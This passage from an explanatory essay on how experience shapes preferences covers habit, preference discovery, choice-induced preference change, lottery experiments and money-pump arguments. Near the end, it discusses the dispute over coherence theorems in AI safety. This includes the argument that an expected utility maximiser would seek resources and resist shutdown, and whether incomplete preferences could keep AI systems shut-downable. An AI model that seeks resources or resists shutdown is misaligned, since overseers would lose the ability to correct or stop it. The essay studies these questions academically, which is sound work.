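In another version, she spends too much whenever her savings are above a certain level and too little whenever they are below it. Her savings keep returning to that level, so again she rarely has a reason to think. Like Omar, she has rules that fit particular circumstances, and her own behaviour keeps her from the circumstances that would test them. Ilut and Valchev's model also suggests how she might stop following these rules. In one of their examples, a change of policy makes people less sure what to do, so they start to think and largely abandon their old habits.

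### Tastes that settle and tastes that tire

Experience can change what people like as well as what they know and can do. The main theorem of Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* rules out circles of improvements for people whose preferences adapt. By his definition, someone who is used to Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris to Berlin once she is used to Paris.

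She can't end up back in a city she has left if her satisfaction can be rated on a single scale and each city satisfies her most when she is used to it. Suppose that when she is used to Berlin, she rates it at 5 and Paris at 6. Once she has moved to Paris and settled in, she rates it at 6 or more, and she will leave only for a city she rates higher still. She would have to rate Berlin above 6 to return, but she never rates it above 5.

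A preference for the familiar isn't enough on its own, however. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three options.

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Each ranking is transitive, and each fits the definition. For instance, she prefers B to A both when she is used to A and when she is used to B. Yet she moves from A to B, from B to C, then back to A, and likes each move. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that people choose among quantities of divisible goods, that small changes in the quantities or in their tastes don't reverse a strict preference, and that more of everything is always better. It also restricts how a person's trade-offs may change with her tastes. These conditions are reasonable for weekly shopping but don't cover a choice among three cities or three vehicles, so someone who gets used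 to each in turn could keep cycling through them.

Even where the theorem holds, a person may get stuck in a poor pattern of spending. The purchases she settles on with a given income may depend on the tastes she started with. A better pattern may exist, but small steps towards it look like losses to her, and the series of improvements that would lead to it may cost more than she has at first. Von Weizsäcker suggests that health care works like this. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, but he thinks two of the three would be better off after switching and getting used to the change. His hypothesis would be hard to test, because few people have got used to more than one system.

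Day, in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, objects that theories of this kind leave out the desire for variety. In his model, a person's taste for something can turn against it after she has had a lot of it. Suppose that someone divides her weekly income between restaurant meals and everything else. Her taste for restaurants is strongest after a week in which she split her money evenly, and weak after a week in which she spent nearly everything or nearly nothing on them. With illustrative numbers, Day's equation becomes

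next week's share = 0.00015 × income² × this week's share × (1 − this week's share).

If she spends 10 per cent on restaurants in the first week, her later behaviour depends on her income.

| Weekly income | Share spent on restaurants |
|---|---|
| £100 | settles at 33% |
| £146 | ends up alternating between 80% and 51% |
| £161 | 35%, 88%, 40%, 93%, 25%, 73% and so on, with no visible pattern |

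Her tastes change by the same rule in every row, and each week she buys what she likes best. Day concludes that, roughly, poor people repeat their choices, people in the middle vary in a predictable way, and rich people become unpredictable. This follows from the equation he chose, and he gives no data that richer people behave so erratically. He also suggests that a similar equation could explain drinking binges. A drinker's taste for alcohol grows slowly from almost nothing until he has a violent binge, which puts him off drinking for a while. Becker and Murphy's smoker, by contrast, settles into a steady habit.

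Day shows that even a perfect planner could make choices like those of Day's consumer, which might look inconsistent to an observer. Suppose a rich person enjoys a skiing holiday most after a year at the beach, and a beach holiday most after a year of skiing. If she understands this about herself, her best plan is to alternate forever, and she will never want to depart from it. She chooses skiing over the beach one year and the beach over skiing the next, but a single stable ranking fits all her choices if we count "skiing after a beach year" and "skiing after a skiing year" as different options.

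Researchers can test the two theories against each other by checking whether people who buy more of something this month want more or less of it next month. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand that found lasting habits, while Day thinks it is obvious that people seek variety. Each is probably right about some goods, since many people eat the same breakfast every day but wouldn't want the same dinner every night.

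### Giving up on a goal

Experience can also change how much weight a person gives each goal. Welsch (2004), in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints*, models someone whose weights shift when one goal becomes harder to reach than another. If the goals are good substitutes, she puts less weight on the harder one, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If they are poor substitutes, she overcompensates by putting more weight on it.

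Suppose a pianist injures her hand. If composing gives her most of what playing gave her, she may come to care mainly about composing. Welsch finds that when two goals are close enough substitutes, the harder one loses all its weight. That would end any conflict between them, because only one would still matter to her. The change could also be hard to undo, because if she no longer cares about playing, she won't practise and so won't discover that her hand has healed.

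If nothing can replace playing, she puts more weight on it as it becomes harder, so she keeps both goals and the conflict between them remains. Adapting to circumstances may therefore remove a conflict or preserve it, depending on how well one goal can replace the other.

### Explaining one's own lapses

*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) examines what happens when someone like Ines, who breaks her resolution every week, never notices that she is less patient than she thinks. The agent in the paper is present-biased, which means that he gives future consequences less weight when he acts than when he plans. He underestimates this bias and never revises the estimate. When he behaves worse than he expected, he looks for another explanation.

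One of their examples is a student who goes to too many parties. We can add numbers to it. Suppose each party gives him 12 units of pleasure, minus one for each party he has already been to that month, and the missed work later takes away 10 units. When he plans ahead, he counts the full loss, so he wants to go to 2 parties. He knows he is a little impatient and thinks he counts 80 per cent of the loss when an invitation arrives, so he expects to go to 4. He actually counts only 60 per cent, so he goes to 6.

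Later he remembers how many parties he went to, but not how attractive each one looked at the time. He assumes that he counted a cost of 8, so he must have expected a starting pleasure of 14 to go to 6 parties. He formed that expectation by averaging his general opinion of parties, which was 12, with his impression of the particular invitations, so that impression must have been 16. As months like this accumulate, his general opinion rises from 12 to 16.

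This makes his behaviour worse. He now averages his inflated opinion of 16 with accurate impressions of 12, expects a pleasure of 14, and counts a cost of 6, so he goes to 8 parties. A student who knew how impatient he was would have stayed at 6. In general, the student's opinion ends up too high by

The weight the agent thinks he gives the future, minus the weight he really gives it, is multiplied by the later cost and divided by the influence of his immediate impression.

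Here that is 0.2 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or 4.

The false belief is stable because the student now predicts his own behavior perfectly. He thinks that parties are worth 16 and that he counts a cost of 8, so he expects to go to 8, and he does. Every month confirms his mistaken theory, as happened with the factory manager who had never considered theft. Experience has left his time inconsistency in place and worsened its effect, since he started 4 parties above the number he wanted and is now 6 above it.

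His mistake shows up when circumstances change. Suppose the later cost rises to 15. He expects to cut back to 4 parties, but he goes to 5. To explain why he cut back so little, he gradually decides that parties are even better than he thought, and he ends up going to 6. Heidhues and colleagues give a similar example of a smoker who learns of a new health risk. He smokes less for a time, then comes to believe more strongly that smoking helps him to concentrate or to socialise.

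Many economists take accurate predictions as a sign that people understand their own self-control. Heidhues and colleagues point out that the student would pass that test. A better test is to ask people how they would respond to a new incentive and then introduce it. They cite a study by Allcott and colleagues in which payday loan borrowers mispredicted how they would react to a change in incentives. A test with prices could also separate this account from rational addiction. The student goes to more parties after a period of going to many, just as Becker and Murphy's smoker smokes more after a period of heavy smoking. But unlike the smoker, the student wouldn't change what he does now if higher prices were announced for next year.

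The model depends on the student never questioning his own patience, however much evidence he has. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that adults have had years to correct such flattering views of themselves and often haven't. The harm also depends on the kind of decision. If he were choosing when to work instead of how much to enjoy himself, he might explain his delays by deciding that he is usually very busy. An ordinary day would then seem like a good chance to work, and he could end up working as a patient person would.

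Heidhues and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prejudice. An employer who wrongly believes that he treats everyone equally has to explain why he keeps hiring from one group. He may conclude that the other applicants are less able, and then discriminate more than he would have if he had recognized his prejudice. Making him aware of it could improve his decisions even if the prejudice stayed the same. Likewise, if the student accepted that he counts only 60 per cent of the later cost, he would drop his inflated opinion of parties and go to 6 instead of 8, although he would be no more patient.

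## What do experiments on people show?

The student who misjudged his own patience wrongly inferred how much he liked parties from how often he went to them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a related effect called choice-induced preference change, in which choosing an option makes a person like it more or like the rejected option less. If this happens, an accidental early choice could shape what the person wants later. Economists have asked people to make the same choices repeatedly, and have often found that their choices become more consistent.

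Both kinds of result have several possible explanations. Participants may be learning what they already liked, their preferences may be changing, or practice may be entrenching a conflict.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household products, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. Students who chose between two products they had first rated about equally tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this shift the spreading of alternatives and the procedure the free-choice paradigm.

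Lee and Holyoak (2023) describe the usual explanation, which is that people are reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. The student finds it unpleasant to have given up something that seemed just as good, so she decides that it wasn't so good after all. On this account, her choice really changed her preference.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the procedure can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further evidence of what the person liked all along.

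Suppose Priya is rating posters. Her true liking for each poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. So a poster she rates 5 is either a 4 she overrated or a 6 she underrated. The experimenter picks two posters she rated 5 and lets her keep one. She keeps the one she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

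| True liking for the two posters | How often | Chosen poster | Rejected poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1/4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Her second ratings are also imprecise, but on average they match her true liking, so they average 5.5 for the chosen poster and 4.5 for the rejected one. She first rated both posters 5, so a gap of one point has opened between her ratings even though her tastes stayed the same.

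The ratings spread apart because the experimenter picked posters with equal first ratings. If Priya had first rated two posters 7 and 3, her actual liking for them would have to be 6 and 4, and her next ratings would on average be two points closer together. Over all possible pairs of posters, the spreading and the narrowing cancel out.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is wrong as stated, but that a more limited version holds. The practical objection still holds, because Brehm's procedure relies on pairs with similar first ratings, and Priya's case shows that the ratings in such pairs can move apart without any change of taste.

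### Designs that avoid the problem

One remedy adds a group of people who rate everything twice before they choose. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any spreading in this group must come from imprecise ratings. In Priya's case it would again be one point. Only the extra spreading among people who choose after the first rating and before the second counts as an effect of choice. Using this control group, Chen and Risen found little or no evidence that choice changes preferences.

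Another remedy is a blind-choice experiment, in which people pick between options they can't see and then find out what they picked. Their pick therefore can't reveal which option they already liked better. Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that researchers have observed spreading in these experiments too.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication of positive results explained it. This effect is modest. A random person who had chosen would show more spreading than a random person from a control group roughly 61 per cent of the time. The average study had only 51 participants, so the evidence depends on the studies taken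 together.

I take this as good evidence that choosing affects later ratings, but weaker evidence that it changes preferences in the strict sense. Brain imaging suggests that in the usual experiments the change happens while people are deciding, not afterwards. A hard choice makes people look at features they had ignored. If Priya notices that one poster would suit her kitchen, she has learned something about the poster, and Stigler and Becker could accept the result without giving up the assumption that tastes are fixed. Blind choice would be harder for them to explain because there is nothing to examine, unless the participants believed that a hidden preference had guided their pick.

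The effect also seems to have limits. Economists usually treat choices as evidence of preferences, so they would have a problem if choosing something made it more desirable even when the choice carried no information. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested for this "mere choice effect" in a large, preregistered online experiment in which participants had money at stake. They found no support for it in decisions under risk.

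This null result doesn't directly contradict the combined studies. A lottery's prizes and chances are written on the screen, which leaves little to reinterpret, while a poster's appeal is vaguer. Giving a higher rating is also free, whereas picking a worse lottery costs money. Researchers could find out which difference matters by running the same experiment with posters and lotteries and putting money at stake in both.

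### Choices that people never made

In a choice blindness experiment, a person chooses between options, and the experimenter then secretly swaps them and presents a rejected option as the person's choice. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected.

Johansson (2013) did this with pairs of faces and then had participants choose from the same pairs again. This time, they more often chose the faces they had first rejected. They also rated those faces as more attractive, even when they rated each face separately at the end of the experiment.

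Imprecise ratings can't easily explain why the ratings of rejected faces rose. A rejected face is, on average, the one the person likes less, so imprecision would make its rating fall, just as the rating of Priya's rejected poster fell from 5 to 4.5.

We can still read the result as learning, though from false evidence. Suppose Priya doesn't know which of two faces she finds more attractive, and she believes her choices match her taste 80 per cent of the time. When the experimenter hands her the photograph she rejected and presents it as her choice, she becomes 80 per cent confident that she prefers that face. In the next round she picks it. If she counts this as independent evidence, her confidence rises to 94 per cent. She reasons much like the student with his parties.

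Or she may really have come to like the face. Both explanations predict the same second choice, but the experimenter can distinguish them by then admitting to the swap. If Priya had only drawn a conclusion about herself, she should withdraw it and go back to the face she first chose, whereas if her taste had changed, she should keep preferring the other one.

### An arbitrary first price

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. For each of several products, the students said whether they would pay that price and then gave the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 from those in the bottom fifth.

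Yet nearly all the students, whatever their numbers, offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An economist who saw only one student's answers would find a sensible ranking and no sign that a different number would have produced different prices.

In another of their experiments, participants considered a low or a high price, then named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. They asked for more when the noise was longer, as we would expect, but over repeated trials those who had started with the high price kept asking for more than those who had started with the low one.

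*Preference Discovery* cites this work as an example of psychological models that often include no stable underlying preferences. On that view, the students had no price for the keyboard until their first answer created one, and they then fitted their later answers around it. This would be path dependence without inconsistency, much as with the two factory managers who started from different first guesses.

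Attempts to repeat these findings have made them look less general. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used ordinary goods and lotteries and found only very weak effects of this kind. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. People may therefore rely more on valuations they already have than the keyboard prices suggest. They are also more likely to have a firm price in mind for something they buy often than for a noise they have never been paid to hear.

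### Discovering tastes, and stopping early

Experimenters can't easily tell whether someone has discovered her true taste for a real food, because they don't know it either. *Preference Discovery* avoids this problem by inventing both the foods and the tastes. In its experiment, 646 people played an online game with imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points per unit, and the points were worth real money. Until a player had bought a unit of a fruit, she saw only a guess at its value, which was too high or too low by a random amount. After that she saw the true value. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points.

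In each round, a player could buy three or six units from a random selection of fruits, and the game lasted 10 or 20 rounds. In the first round, about 43 per cent of players bought what looked best given what they knew. By the last round, the share had risen to 65 per cent in the 10-round game and 69 per cent in the 20-round game.

Players sometimes bought more of one fruit than another and later did the reverse. These reversals became rarer after the fifth round. The values never changed, so the reversals had to come from learning or error. Errors were common. In 21 per cent of choices, a player took a fruit when she knew that another on offer was worth more, though the difference was usually less than ten points.

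The players also stopped exploring before they knew all their tastes. In the long game, players had tried about 87 per cent of the goods by the end, and 86 per cent of players tried nothing new in the last three rounds. About a third had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed at least one fruit that was in fact better than bread. At the end, players underestimated the fruits they had never tried by 15 points on average.

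This is the same pessimism as in the hot stove effect, but it doesn't require a bad experience. A single taste revealed a fruit's exact value, so no player could give up on a good fruit after an unlucky try. But a low guess about its value was enough to stop a player from ever trying it. The losses in this game were small, and by round 20 players earned 95 per cent of what they could have earned with full knowledge. Losses could be much larger when choosing a house or a career, which people can't sample a unit at a time.

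Stopping early can even be sensible. Trying the bicycle made sense for Mara if she had a few journeys left to benefit from it, but an earlier version of *Preference Discovery* shows that some trials lose more than they can be expected to gain. Suppose a fruit is equally likely to be worth 45 or 66 points, appears in a quarter of rounds, and competes only with bread, which is worth 65. A player who tries one unit loses 9.5 points on average, since the fruit's expected value is 55.5. If it turns out to be worth 66, she gains one point over bread on each of the three units she can buy when it appears. Because there is only an even chance of that, she expects to gain about 0.4 points per remaining round. She would need 26 more rounds to make up the loss, so in a game of 20 rounds she should never try the fruit.

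In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude that a person's choices will eventually become stable but need not match her true preferences. In their model, people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are poor, impatient, risk-averse or short-lived. They are also less likely to learn how much they like goods that are rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities. Someone who chooses consistently may therefore have stopped looking before she discovered what she likes.

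The game shows that people may settle into stable choices without knowing their own tastes, even when those tastes are fixed and one try reveals them perfectly. It can't show whether people have fixed tastes to discover in real life, because the experimenters supplied the tastes.

### The same choice five times

In 2022 and 2023, 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn took part in an experiment that tested whether repetition alone makes people more consistent. The researchers made 15 menus of two to four lotteries each, drawn from a set of seven, and showed every menu five times. Participants learned nothing about the results until the end, when the researchers picked one of the 75 decisions at random and played out the chosen lottery for money. Participants could also decline to choose from a menu, but if that decision was picked, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents.

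| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| All choices fit one ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| All fit, or all but one | 56% | 78.5% |
| At least one violation of transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Declined to choose at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Simulated participants who chose at random hardly ever came within one choice of fitting a ranking, so the scores in the table are hard to reach by luck. Consistency also tended to last. Of the people whose choices fitted a ranking in the fourth round, 90 per cent made choices that fitted one in the fifth.

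Some of the apparent inconsistency was probably indifference, since someone who likes two lotteries equally may pick one now and the other later. When the researchers combined all five rounds and allowed for ties, 26 per cent of participants fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and more than half of these people had at least one tie. Nobody always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This fits Regenwetter and colleagues' finding that stable cycles are rare, although May and Tversky had found cyclic patterns in their students' choices.

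The participants may have discovered their preferences during the experiment or made them up along the way. When participants had chosen differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and fifth rounds, the researchers asked which lottery they preferred now, without reminding them which choice came later. They named their later choice in 71 per cent of cases and their earlier one in about 26 per cent. We would expect this if they had discovered what they liked, but they may also have settled on an answer by chance and remembered it.

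Remembering separate answers doesn't explain all of the improvement. If people had only formed a habit for each menu, as Omar did for each day of the week, they would have repeated themselves more but had little reason to become more transitive. The proportion who violated transitivity fell by half, so participants must have carried something from one menu to another, most likely an opinion of each lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result also makes it less likely that participants came to like the lotteries simply by choosing them.

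One pair of menus tested this carrying-over more severely. The second menu offered the same lotteries as the first, but with every chance of winning halved. Anyone who weights outcomes by their probabilities should make the same choice from both menus. The share of people who chose differently fell only from 32 to 25 per cent, a drop that could plausibly be due to chance. People seem to have learned to compare these lotteries more consistently, but they may not have learned a general rule.

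Earlier experiments disagree about how far repetition helps. John Hey showed 53 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries on five different days and reported no evidence that they learned to choose more rationally. Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt showed 54 students the same 20 pairs four times and found that violations fell even though the students got no feedback. *Preference Discovery* also discusses an experiment by Van de Kuilen and Wakker, who found that people came closer to the standard theory when they saw the results of their choices but not when they only repeated them. The gaps between Hey's sessions may matter. In St Andrews and Bonn, the average participant made all 75 decisions in about 16 minutes, so she could easily have remembered comparisons that she would have forgotten by the next day.

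The proportion of people who declined to choose barely changed. People declined most often when the two lotteries had complicated probabilities and neither was clearly safer, and 20 people declined that choice all five times. Their preferences may have been incomplete, and repetition couldn't resolve this. But this pair also had the smallest average prizes, so they may have decided that choosing wasn't worth the effort.

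### When practice helps

Repetition seems to remove inconsistency when the same options recur in different combinations and the person forms a view of each one. A participant who had chosen A over B and B over C soon had to choose between A and C, and the fall in violations suggests that she used the views she had already formed. Feedback can also help, but only with options the person still tries. In the fruit game, players' choices became steadier, but they remained mistaken about the fruits they hadn't tried, and buying the same three fruits for more rounds would not have corrected those mistakes.

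Repetition can also reinforce a mistake if people take their earlier answers as evidence of what they want. This can happen with choice blindness and with prices that start from an arbitrary number, though the person may still end up with a consistent ranking. These experiments are therefore better evidence that early accidents shape preferences than that experience locks in a cycle. In the fifth round, the choices of 42.5 per cent of participants still didn't fit a strict ranking, but this isn't good evidence of a lock-in either, because some were indifferent and others might have become consistent in a sixth round.

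Omar's week suggests a more direct test. Researchers could find three lotteries, A, B and C, that people value about equally. One group would compare A with B on Mondays, B with C on Wednesdays, and C with A on Fridays, each in a different room. Another group would see all three pairs in every session. If people form separate habits in separate settings, up to a quarter of the first group should settle into a cycle, and far fewer of the second group should. The researchers could then offer everyone all three lotteries at once and see whether the people with cycles change their later choices between pairs.

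## Would an agent gain by removing its inconsistencies?

If the experiment did find people whose choices settle into a cycle, they might be better off without the cycle. The best-known reason is that somebody could exploit it to take their money, one trade at a time.

### A pump at £20 a trade

Tom still prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to the car, and the car to cycling. Suppose he travels on yearly passes and would pay £20 to swap any pass for one he likes better. A dealer who knows this can make him three offers.

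1. Tom holds a bicycle pass. The dealer offers him a car pass in exchange for the bicycle pass and £20. Tom prefers the car to cycling, so he pays.
2. The dealer offers him a bus pass in exchange for the car pass and £20. Tom prefers the bus to the car, so he pays.
3. The dealer offers him the bicycle pass back in exchange for the bus pass and £20. Tom prefers cycling to the bus, so he pays.

Tom now has the pass he started with and £60 less, and the dealer can offer him the same trades again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) makes the same argument with the example of a professor who pays a dean $20 at a time to swap job contracts, and then examines its assumptions.

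The money-pump argument assumes that Tom accepts every offer of something he prefers. But he could refuse to pay anything for a swap. Gustafsson replies that if Tom really prefers the car, he must prefer it by some margin and so be willing to pay something for it. The pump would still work if the dealer charged only a penny a trade.

The three offers also work only if Tom doesn't anticipate them. Suppose he knows the whole series in advance and reasons backwards from the end. If he ever holds the bus pass, he will pay to trade it for the bicycle pass. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the bicycle pass and £60 less, while refusing it would leave him with the car pass and £20 less. He would refuse the second offer, so he accepts the first and pays only £20, for a pass he prefers to the one he had.

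Foresight doesn't protect Tom from a different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The dealer first asks for £20 to go away and leave Tom with his bicycle pass. If Tom refuses, the dealer will offer him a free swap to the bus pass, and if he refuses that too, a free swap to the car pass. Tom knows that he would take the car pass at the end, so when offered the bus pass he would be choosing between the bus and the car, and he would take the bus. At the start, then, he is choosing between cycling at a cost of £20 and the bus for nothing. He prefers cycling even at that price, so correctly predicting his own choices leads him to pay £20 for a pass he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

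Tom would escape if he decided at the start to refuse every offer and then stuck to it. But this means turning down a free car pass at the end, when he prefers the car to the bicycle. Gustafsson thinks Tom would have no good reason to do that, because a choice should depend only on the options still ahead, and an old decision is no more relevant than money already spent. If Tom instead changes his preferences so that he no longer wants the car, his preferences are no longer cyclic and he has conceded the argument.

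This is a strong case that Tom's preferences are irrational, but it doesn't show that he would gain by changing them. If he holds firm, he loses nothing to the dealer, whether or not his reasons are good. Gustafsson himself says that the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm. Tom's gain from changing his preferences would depend heavily on how often he meets such a dealer, which doesn't matter for Gustafsson's argument.

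### The potential addict

Tom's tastes stay the same throughout the series. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a "potential addict", whose tastes change because of what he does. At first he ranks trying a drug and then stopping highest, never trying it second, and trying it and continuing last. Once he has tried it, he prefers to continue. Suppose, for illustration, that the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 by his initial ranking.

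Unlike Leo, the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model, he does not expect to agree with his own later decisions. In 1955, Robert Strotz asked what someone should do if he expects to depart from his own plans. Philosophers now usually distinguish three kinds of chooser.

| Chooser | What he does | What he must be able to do | Value by his first ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tries the drug, meaning to stop, and continues | Rank the plans by his present taste | 0 |
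| Sophisticated | Never tries it | Predict his later taste | 6 |
| Resolute | Tries it and stops | Keep to a plan when he would rather not | 10 |

The naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether he will carry it out, and ends up with the worst of the three outcomes. The sophisticated chooser sees that he would not stop, so he rules out the plan to stop and compares the two remaining outcomes. Strotz pointed out that such a person may also bind himself in advance. If a friend could prevent him from continuing, he would pay up to 4 for it, the difference between 10 and 6.

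Resolve is useful, but few people can be certain they have it. Someone who thinks he will stop with probability *p* expects 10*p* from trying the drug, so he should try it only if *p* is above 0.6. If he believes *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, he is choosing naively rather than resolutely, because he expects 8 but gets 3 on average, half the 6 he would have had by staying away.

Cohen and Axelrod's test, whether a change is better by both the old and the new standard, cannot settle this case, because continuing to take the drug is worse by his first ranking and stopping is worse by his second. But when he decides whether to try the drug, he has only the first ranking, and by that ranking he gains from foresight or resolve without changing his tastes.

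### Gaps are safer than cycles

Gustafsson also offers a money pump against incomplete preferences. Mara can't rank reading on the bus against fresh air on the bicycle, even if the bus comes with a free coffee. Suppose she has a place on the bus with coffee. Someone offers to swap it for the bicycle, and since she has no preference, she may accept. He then offers to swap the bicycle for a place on the bus without coffee. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again and end up without the coffee she could have kept.

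Mara doesn't have to make both swaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Mara turned down the bus with coffee, and the bus without coffee is worse, so under this rule she keeps the bicycle. She can follow the rule without acting against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the bus without coffee to the bicycle.

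Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the rule forced Mara to give up one option for another she liked less. The forbidden option would be worse than something she had already turned down, and by transitivity so would the option she was left with. But then, when she was about to turn down that earlier option, she would have seen that everything ahead was worse and kept it.

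Tom's preferences aren't transitive, so the proof doesn't cover him. In the Upfront Money Pump, the rule would make him refuse the car pass at the end, because it is worse than the bus pass he had turned down. He would keep his bicycle pass and his £20, but the rule would override his preference for the swap, whereas for Mara it settles a choice that her preferences leave open.

Gustafsson has a longer series of offers that is certain to make an agent with incomplete preferences pay, but his argument assumes that options no longer available are irrelevant. Once the coffee has gone, he sees nothing irrational in taking the bus without it. Thornley is asking how capable AI systems would behave, and his argument is stronger on that question, because such a system has good reason to follow a rule that lets it avoid losses without giving anything up, whether or not rationality demands it. However,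 the rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and a boundedly rational agent may forget.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Completeness matters in this dispute because an agent with incomplete preferences can't maximise expected utility, the average score described earlier. Some writers on AI safety have argued that a capable AI system would maximise expected utility, since otherwise it would throw away things it values. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another in some way and better in none. They often go on to argue that an expected utility maximiser would seek resources and resist shutdown.

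Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives the conditions, including completeness and transitivity, under which an agent maximises expected utility, but it does not address losses. Dutch book arguments do, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It links maximising expected utility to avoiding inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

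In the discussion that followed, a critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches can bring it back to its starting point with less money. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. The critic acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it excludes only cycles, so it doesn't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses.

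The critic mainly replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that nobody should expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics. They also agreed that coherence theorems can't show by themselves that AI is dangerous, since someone still has to argue that the system would have goals. Thornley is still right that a defence of completeness needs its own argument, and that point is about more than wording.

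### A committee and its contract

Wentworth, who made one such argument, had earlier defended incomplete preferences. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) compared an agent with such preferences to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. Nobody can drain the committee's money through a series of trades, yet no utility function describes its choices.

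Wentworth argued that committees of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. They also suit path-dependent systems, such as financial markets. A market's investments depend on which of its traders got rich earlier, and the traders will never vote to redistribute their wealth. Wentworth suggested that a person may be more like a committee of negotiating subagents, each with its own utility function, than like a single maximiser, but he gave no experiment to support this hypothesis.

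Four years later he withdrew the claim that such a committee loses nothing. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses the example of a two-person committee, John and David, who rate pizzas as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

From time to time, somebody offers them a random replacement for the pizza they have. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

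They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on pepperoni with some probability. They set the probabilities so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. Suppose this turns ten mushroom evenings into anchovy evenings and ten anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings. Overall, they have ten more pepperoni evenings and ten fewer mushroom evenings, and each gains ten points. Wentworth now argues that if a committee keeps signing contracts whenever they help, it will end up choosing like a single utility maximiser.

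This is a good argument that gaps can leave an agent worse off, but it assumes a lot about the committee. John and David must agree on which offers are likely to come, or there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. They must also agree on how to divide the gains. And they have to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, which the post acknowledges is odd. When David has to give up the anchovy pizza, he would rather keep it, so the contract is useful only if it binds him, just as the potential addict needs a friend to stop him.

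The result matters for AI safety because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If a system can gain by completing its preferences, this safeguard might not last. Thornley's rule for avoiding losses gives some protection against money pumps, but an agent that follows it might still accept a contract for the extra gains.

### What a bounded agent gets from its conflicts

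March argued that unclear goals are often a form of intelligence, and that people who advise on decisions shouldn't treat them simply as a fault to correct. An eighteen-year-old student who can't rank law against medicine has a reason to take a course in each. If she ranked them immediately, just to make her preferences complete, she would be relying on a guess about her future tastes and might never take the course that could correct it.

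In Cyert and DeGroot's theory, a learner with a complete provisional ranking would still take the course for what it could tell her about her tastes, so she gets the benefit of exploring without any inconsistency. This reply to March works when she can list the tastes she might turn out to have and assign them probabilities. March's case is stronger for someone who can't, because her later goals may include things she hasn't yet thought of.

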